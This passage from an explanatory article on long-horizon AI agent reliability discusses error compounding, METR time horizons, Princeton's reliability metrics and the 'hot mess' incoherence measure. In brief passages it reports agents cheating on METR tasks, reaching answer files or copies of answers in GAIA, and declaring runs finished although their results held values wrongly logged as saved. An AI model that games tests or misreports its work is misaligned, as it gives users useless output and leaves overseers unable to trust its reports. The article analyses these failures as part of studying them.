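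Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks instead of merely continuing text. They also noticed that the models' working did not refer to their earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers helps with a running total, which a model can recalculate from the original list, but an agent repairing a large program has to build on its earlier work.

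Realistic work shows signs of the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and found that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. In the programming and computer-use runs, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

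This ratio probably exaggerates how much one error causes the next. Hard tasks and weak models produce many wrong steps, so wrong steps would often occur in a row even if none caused the next. Many of the later errors were also direct consequences of an earlier one, such as commands that relied on a file the agent had failed to create. The invented histories are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose how many errors each contained.

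### Summaries that leave things out

If old errors do harm, removing them from the context might help. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it kept a correct total for longer. But Mittal found that as tasks grew longer, agents that carried forward a shortened history lost accuracy faster than agents that kept the full history. When Mittal gave all the operations in a single prompt, success fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary version, though from a lower starting point. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

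The two results are compatible if the effect of deleting text depends on whether the agent still needs it. To update a running total, a model needs only the latest total, the next word and the list of numbers, so older turns don't help and may hurt. Mittal says that shortening the history removed working that the agent had produced and still relied on. Mittal's comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of context length. Length did matter in the web-agent study that Albayaydh and colleagues review, even though the necessary information was still in the context.

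Many agents now face this choice routinely. When the history of a long task no longer fits into the context, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which may omit a constraint, a failed attempt or a safety instruction that matters later. Letting agents write their own notes does not reliably solve this problem. In the second version of their agent software, Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad whose contents appeared in the context at every step. On long and very long tasks, it clearly helped none of the ten models and made six worse. The researchers blame the steps and context space that note-taking used up.

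A summary can also be wrong about what the agent has done. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They then had both models continue each run from several versions of its history, while the saved value stayed wrong.

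With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few items right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the figure fell to 44%, even though the history now showed the correct answer. One possible reason is that the models did not return to an item that appeared finished. When they left the error visible and added a note identifying it and giving the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length.

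The helpful note came as a message from the user, which may have given it extra weight. The researchers also edited histories by hand instead of testing automatic summaries. Still, a summary could easily contain the same kind of falsehood, because an accurate summary of a history that contains a mistake would repeat it. In the larger set of runs from which these 319 came, agents declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of those, the result contained a wrong value that the agent's history listed as successfully saved.

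### How often one mistake decides the outcome

Mittal describes errors as "absorbing", meaning that once an agent goes wrong it rarely recovers. Wang, Wen and colleagues provide some support for this. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the original faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the final failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. However, this sample leaves out every run in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded.

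Results are more favourable in samples that include successful runs. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that four models made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%), often within a few steps. Rahman and colleagues report that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. The two recovery rates differ partly because Duan and colleagues counted an error as repaired once the immediate problem was gone, whereas Rahman and colleagues required the whole task to succeed. Agents recovered from many errors by either standard, so the simplest version of the formula is too pessimistic about realistic work.

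None of the four experiments on task length included the strongest models of December 2026. Khanal and colleagues tested only open models, HORIZON tested two models from 2025, and some of Mittal's models are older. The task lengths at which these agents failed are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Sinha and colleagues' results also show that such limits can change quickly. In a separate test, they gave models a list of words in one prompt and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered immediately managed at most six words. Claude 4 Sonnet, writing out its reasoning, managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If any uncorrected error makes the total wrong, GPT-5 made about one such error in every 9,750 additions.

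## How long are the tasks agents can finish, and how reliably?

The experiments on lengthened tasks used a few kinds of work and mostly older or smaller models. To follow the strongest models over several years, researchers need one scale that covers everything from a quick web search to a week of engineering. METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them. Its time horizons, the task lengths at which an agent is expected to succeed 50% or 80% of the time, are the most famous evidence of how fast agents are improving. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much longer people must wait for agents that can do the same tasks more reliably.

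### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has revised it since. Version 1.1 of the task suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Typical instructions are "implement this function" or "train this classifier", according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two statisticians at UC Berkeley.

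METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

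The agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail. METR uses software and manual checks to flag attempts in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score.

METR fits the log-logistic curve described earlier to each agent's results. The curve gives the odds of success on a task of length t as (T₅₀/t)^β, where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is T₅₀ divided by 4^(1/β). GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes imply a β of about 0.81. Doubling the task's length from 2 hours 17 minutes then lowers the chance of success from 50% to 36%, and halving it raises the chance to 64%. A constant hazard would give 25% and 71%.

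A horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the code might need less. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task rather than a long one, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's idea of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. In that kind of work, an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

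### From a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6

In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR moved to version 1.1, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America attributes to the original plot is closer to the pace since 2023 than to the seven months METR first reported.

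Some of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 with the new suite, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new suite also has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human times for only five of them.

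Horizons have kept growing quickly since then. On version 1.1, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is roughly 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one every four months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because of the limits of the suite.

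Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on November 20, 2026, with tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about one working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

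This is near the top of what Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January 2026. Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called these forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If a working week is 40 hours, the leading models had reached the 40-hour mark by late November.

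METR observed the exponential trend rather than building it into its curves. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fitting makes no use of release dates, and they do not dispute the growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It could not usefully test an S-shaped trend, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because until growth slows, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. The chart shows no sign of growth levelling off, but it could look the same a year before that happened.

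### How much shorter the 80% horizon is

The table compares the two horizons for four models. The figures for the first three come from the original task suite, and tdo quotes most of them. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from version 1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1 hour 26 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 (2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
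| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 11 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons appears to be widening fast. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. If that continued, the length of tasks agents can finish half the time would grow much faster than the length they can finish 80% of the time.

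But the ratio of 11 depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success at very short tasks, so when an agent fails some of them, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures at tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio would then be a little over four, about the same as for Claude Opus 4.

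Those failures were real, and they are the sort of unreliability that worries users, but they are little evidence of whether the agent can do a two-hour task. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by as much as 35% and the 80% horizons rose by as much as 100%, and both changes narrow the gap between the two horizons.

METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which makes the ratio between the horizons identical for all of them. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's usual method on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy. The slopes may still differ, because 228 tasks may be too few to estimate a separate one for each model. But the apparent widening in the table is weak evidence of a real one.

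If the ratio for the leading models of November 2026 is between 4.3 and 11, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 3.5 to 9 hours. Inferences from other benchmarks can give very different answers. Naam cites a reconstruction that puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratio would be 1.5, far lower than for any model in the table, so the two figures probably do not measure the same thing.

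### How long a stricter standard delays agents

The delays given earlier for GPT-5 and for a constant hazard are cases of one formula. If D is a steady doubling time and R is the 50% horizon divided by the horizon at a stricter standard, then

delay = D × log₂ R

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a horizon ten times shorter is 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10), or 12 months, behind. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (a constant hazard), its horizon at 99% success is 69 times shorter than at 50%, which is 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. Agents that could finish a 40-hour task half the time in November 2026 would then finish it 99% of the time by about September 2028.

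| Stricter standard | Ratio to 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success, GPT-5's measured gap | 5.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 93% success, constant hazard | 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 99% success, constant hazard | 69 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99% success, logistic curve with GPT-5's slope | 285 | 29 months | 57 months |

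If the length of task agents can finish keeps doubling at a steady rate, and a stricter reliability standard shortens that length by a fixed factor, then agents will meet the stricter standard after a fixed delay. The standard doesn't limit how long a task they can eventually finish.

The wait gets longer if growth slows. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The reasoning is presumably that a company can multiply a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. The November update, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, does not show this slowdown yet. If growth stopped altogether and the gap were tenfold, agents stuck at 40-hour tasks for 50% success would be stuck at four-hour tasks for about 93%.

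The calculation also fails if the two horizons grow at different rates. Suppose the gap is tenfold today, the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the stricter horizon doubles every five months. The stricter horizon would need about 17 months to reach today's 50% horizon. In two years the gap would be about 36-fold, and the stricter horizon would need another 26 months to reach the 50% horizon of that date. Agents would still become dependable at tasks of any given length, but the lag between the two horizons would keep growing.

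METR's formula probably cannot be extrapolated as far as 99% reliability, because a few easy tasks can greatly change the slope it uses. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds and Opus 4.6 one of roughly 15 seconds, even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is five times as long. If those estimates were right, Anthropic's newer and more capable model would be less dependable at short tasks than GPT-5. The raw figures for Opus 4.6 do suggest that success curves are getting shallower, and if they are, 99% horizons would be much shorter than they would otherwise be.

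Growth in the 50% horizon would not remove failures unrelated to task length, such as misreading 2% of all instructions. Developers would have to reduce those separately before an agent could reach 99% reliability.

### How much depends on METR's choices

With so few long tasks, small decisions about method can change the estimates a lot. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also calculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of tasks in which the agent had to optimise something, such as a machine learning program. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much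 a few tasks can affect an estimate.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that four fifths of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four fifths of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. One tentative correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The same noise lowers 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, so correcting for it would narrow the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

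*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the trend. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, whereas this analysis allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and guesses. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

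The doubling time is steadier because errors that affect every task equally don't change it. If every task were twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. A factor of 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Errors that vary with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gives harder tasks to stronger people. If it does, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than their recorded times, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's overestimates of the longest tasks would mean that growth was slower than it appears.

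Nguyen and Fithian question the use of human time as a scale for task difficulty. They estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long people needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for developers than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

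This matters for reliability because the 80% horizons of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 all lie between 20 and 25 minutes. A task's length makes so little difference to an agent's success in this range that exactly where the curve crosses 80% means little. The finding also suggests that some of the rapid growth of 2024 was easier than it looked, because models were passing through the flat range. The flat range can't explain the growth from o3 to Opus 4.6, because both models' 50% horizons were well above 30 minutes.

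Another objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. The original study scored tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like difficult real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a good reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as the ability to do any week of an engineer's job. METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks and adds that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. But the 30% figure describes models from March 2025 or earlier, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show how fast agents are improving. If progress on messy tasks is a fixed number of doublings behind progress on tidy ones, messiness also delays progress without slowing its rate.

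### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

Many users care about a much larger gap than the one between 50% and 80% success. Some commentators worried that Claude Mythos Preview had broken the chart of 50% success because it could do nearly all of METR's tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% and still more at 95%. He argued that a chart of 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Without data at 95% or 99%, we do not know whether those curves will keep rising.

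Besides faulty tasks, METR gives other practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time how long people take. The result would also depend much more on methodological choices. METR expects the trend at higher reliability levels to be similar, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other.

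METR's six to eight runs per task can show that an agent is fairly dependable, but they are also too few to show that it is dependable enough to work without supervision. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. Being 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row.

METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, six runs per task would have given mixed results on 97% of the tasks. Success on tasks of this length therefore depends mostly on which task the agent receives, and much less on chance differences between runs.

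To become more reliable on the tasks it always fails, GPT-5 has to learn to do them. Running it again or making it more consistent wouldn't help. Opus 4.6, by contrast, was often inconsistent on much longer tasks. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra. Greater consistency alone would have made a large difference on the ten tasks it solved unreliably.

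Marcus is right that METR's chart uses a low standard of reliability, and that its steepness is no evidence about 99% reliability. But he acknowledges that the 80% version has "the same general shape", at a much lower level, so the trend need not be a result of the low standard. This is what we would expect if a stricter standard delayed agents without stopping them, at least up to 80%. Above that, we don't have the evidence, and both sides are extrapolating. Marcus's better argument is that exponential trends rarely last, just as a baby that doubles its weight in its first few months won't keep growing at that rate. He also thinks that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and formal verification, which may help much less where results are hard to check.

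### When an agent cheats on the test

How METR scores cheating can affect its estimates more than any choice of curve. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. That is a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings, which would take more than 16 months at the current pace.

The range is so wide partly because success falls slowly with task length, so a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, an agent with an 11-hour horizon would succeed at 42% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon would succeed at 91%. A rule that turned about half of all 16-hour runs from failures into successes would therefore account for the whole difference. The 270-hour figure is also at least nine times the length of any task in version 1.1.

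Counting every run in which a model cheats as a failure can understate its ability, because the model may also have been able to do the task properly. But a user who needs a working program gets nothing useful from an agent that passes the tests only by cheating. For that user, the 11-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, is the better guide, though the agent still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

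## Do more capable models behave more consistently?

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails erratically. Two research programmes have tried to measure the difference by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. At Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues found that the longer models work on a problem, the more their errors vary from run to run.

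Both findings seem to suggest that greater capability won't make agents reliable. But each finding depends on how the researchers scored repeated runs, and both scores can move in a misleading direction.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance isn't enough. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measured these with twelve metrics scored from 0 to 1.

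Consistency includes the outcome score (2p − 1)² described earlier, where p is an agent's success rate on a task. The researchers also compare how the agent worked in each pair of runs, including how often it used each type of action and how similar the order of actions was. Another metric, exp(−CV), measures variation in cost, time and other resources, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The best agent scores 0.81 on this metric, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 21% around the average, and the worst scores 0.68, or about 39%.

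Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and had GPT-4o paraphrase each instruction five times.

To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was of having succeeded. Calibration is high if an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two:

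predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Safety is 1 minus the chance that the agent breaks a rule times the average severity of the violation, as judged by another AI model. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because a rare catastrophe would almost disappear in an average. Their overall score is

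reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Outcomes, actions and resources each make up a third of the consistency score. Predictability is the Brier score alone.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The February 2026 version covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds.

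Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the newest models are all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark, presumably GAIA, and 0.84 on the other. GPT-5.5 averages 71.1% accuracy and 0.84 reliability across the two benchmarks, which puts it sixth of the 15 models.

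The table sorts the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy, divides them into groups of five, and gives the average scores for each group.

| Group | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Outcome consistency alone | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate five | 33% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Most accurate five | 77% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

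Accuracy more than doubles from the bottom group to the top, while reliability rises by 0.12. This comparison understates the gain in reliability, because even the weakest agents start at 0.73 and have little room to improve. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the shortfall shrinks by about two thirds for accuracy and a little under half for reliability. Reliability still improves more slowly, but the difference is smaller by this measure.

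About 70% of the gain in reliability comes from predictability. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score, which depends on accuracy even though they intended their metrics to be independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.81 for predictability, about what it would get by always reporting 100% confidence. Its discrimination score is 0.54, barely better than chance.

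Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its successes and failures. If it succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its ratings are right on average but don't show which tasks went wrong.

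Discrimination affects the cost of using agents. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and a person has time to check 20 of them. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeded, checking the 20 tasks it is least sure about will find four of the 20 failures on average. With perfect discrimination, the same checking would find all 20. Poor discrimination therefore makes people check nearly everything, even when the agent is usually right.

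The other results are mixed. Most agents cope well with failed tools and altered data formats, but some lose much of their accuracy when the instructions are reworded. This happens more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer service agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a small misreading of a research question in GAIA can send an agent on a completely different search. Agents also tend to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

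### How the benchmarks and the averaging affect the result

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and one of them is very small. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. An agent's accuracy on so few tasks is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way. The tracker weights both benchmarks equally, so each τ-bench task counts more than six times as much as each GAIA task.

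Removing the faulty tasks raised nearly every agent's predictability and safety. An agent that confidently solves a task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't explain their slow progress.

GAIA had other problems. The Princeton team checked its software and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, see from a file path which benchmark they were taking, or look up the answers on websites that host copies. A missing component also made them fail every task that used an Excel spreadsheet. Failing a task every time lowers accuracy but counts as perfect consistency, so this fault would have made agents look less capable and more consistent than they were. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

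It also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The original version gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the February results, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Because of the mistake, these figures were the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The tracker's scores now range from 0.55 to 0.87.

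The corrected scores are slightly too high, because five runs of a task with a 50% chance of success can never split evenly between success and failure. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2. With K runs, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K, where C is the true consistency. GPT-5.5's score of 0.71 therefore suggests a true value of about 0.64.

Testing conditions may also have hidden some progress. The researchers turned off the randomness in models' word choice where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran with their usual settings. Reasoning models are mostly newer, so the newer models were at a disadvantage on consistency.

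How much consistency rises with accuracy also depends on which metrics the score averages. An agent that reaches the right answer by two different routes loses points for consistency, which makes sense if somebody has to audit its work but not if only the result matters. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that users can leave out the action metrics. From the least accurate group to the most accurate, the full consistency score rises by 0.05, but outcome consistency alone by 0.10.

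Outcome consistency also dips in the middle group. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency, because it fails most tasks in every run. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways. That may be true, but a small model can also be consistent because it can't do the task.

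### A slow climb or a plateau

Rabanser and colleagues describe the slow progress in reliability as an "industry-wide plateau", but agents may become able to do harder tasks reliably even while these metrics stay flat. As a model improves, it begins to succeed every time at tasks it used to complete half the time, and occasionally at harder tasks it always failed before. If it is still erratic on as wide a range of tasks as before, its average consistency may hardly change.

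This would reconcile the Princeton results with METR's finding that 80% horizons have grown along with 50% horizons. It also fits the dip in the middle of the table. On a fixed set of tasks, consistency should be high when an agent fails nearly all of them, lower when many are near the limit of its ability, and high again when most are well within its ability. Whether a more capable model is more consistent therefore depends on whether it is also given harder tasks.

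Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They therefore do not believe a straight-line projection from the February results, which would reach 100% reliability in three years. They think autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and that language-model agents are not on course to reach it.

Their expectation implies a long delay rather than a ceiling. If it took three years to get from 90% to 99%, it would take another three to get from 99% to 99.9%, and nine to get from 99% to 99.999%. We can't work out the real delay from the Princeton reliability scores, because each score is an average of three quite different quantities, not a success rate. The top agent on the tracker scores 0.87 but fails a quarter of its tasks.

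The researchers also consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that, and developers keep giving them harder tasks. Without perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable, and therefore how useful, they are.

### How the "hot mess" theory began

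Hägele and colleagues study whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They mainly want to know whether future AI failures will resemble accidents or the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The idea comes from a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the paper. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein observed that people are the most intelligent animals but constantly undermine their own plans. He proposed that greater intelligence tends to make an agent less coherent, or more of "a hot mess".

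To test this, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 researchers, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning, to help with a small survey. Some listed animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal could explain their behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

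Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. People may also find it harder to recognise the goals of intelligent creatures. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

The essay also explains why a less coherent agent might achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles while that share falls from 60% to 50%, effectiveness still rises by two thirds.

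### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* replaces people's opinions with a standard calculation from statistics. Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and its variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Then

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

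A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0. When incoherence is close to 1, nearly all of the error comes from variation between runs.

The formula is easiest to understand for a single task that an agent either passes or fails. If a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and p is the chance of a pass, the average result is p. The target is 1, so bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to an error of 1 − p, which is the failure rate. Dividing variance by error gives an incoherence of p, so a model becomes more "incoherent" on such a task the more often it succeeds.

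Over many such tasks, incoherence is the chance that an agent would succeed on a second attempt after a randomly chosen failure. Bias² is the chance that two separate attempts at the same task both fail. If someone can recognise failures and let the agent start again, one retry removes the variance part of the error.

A model with high incoherence can therefore still be reliable. Suppose an older model has a total error of 0.40, with 30% of it from variance, and a newer model has a total error of 0.04, with 80% of it from variance. The newer model is more incoherent, but its error from variance is only 0.032, compared with 0.12 for the older model.

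| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Incoherence | 30% | 80% |
| Variance | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| Bias² | 0.28 | 0.008 |

The newer model is far more "incoherent", but its variance has fallen by almost three quarters. Variance makes up a larger share of its error only because bias fell even faster. On pass-or-fail tasks, the older model would fail 40% of the time on the first attempt and 28% even with one retry, compared with 4% and 0.8% for the newer model.

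The Princeton scores contain a real example. Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so an agent's average variance is a quarter of the gap between its consistency score and 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker has a variance of 0.05 and an incoherence of 6%, while the most accurate has a variance of about 0.04 and an incoherence of 19%. The more accurate agent is therefore three times as incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, although it fails a quarter as often and varies less from run to run.

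### Longer reasoning and larger models

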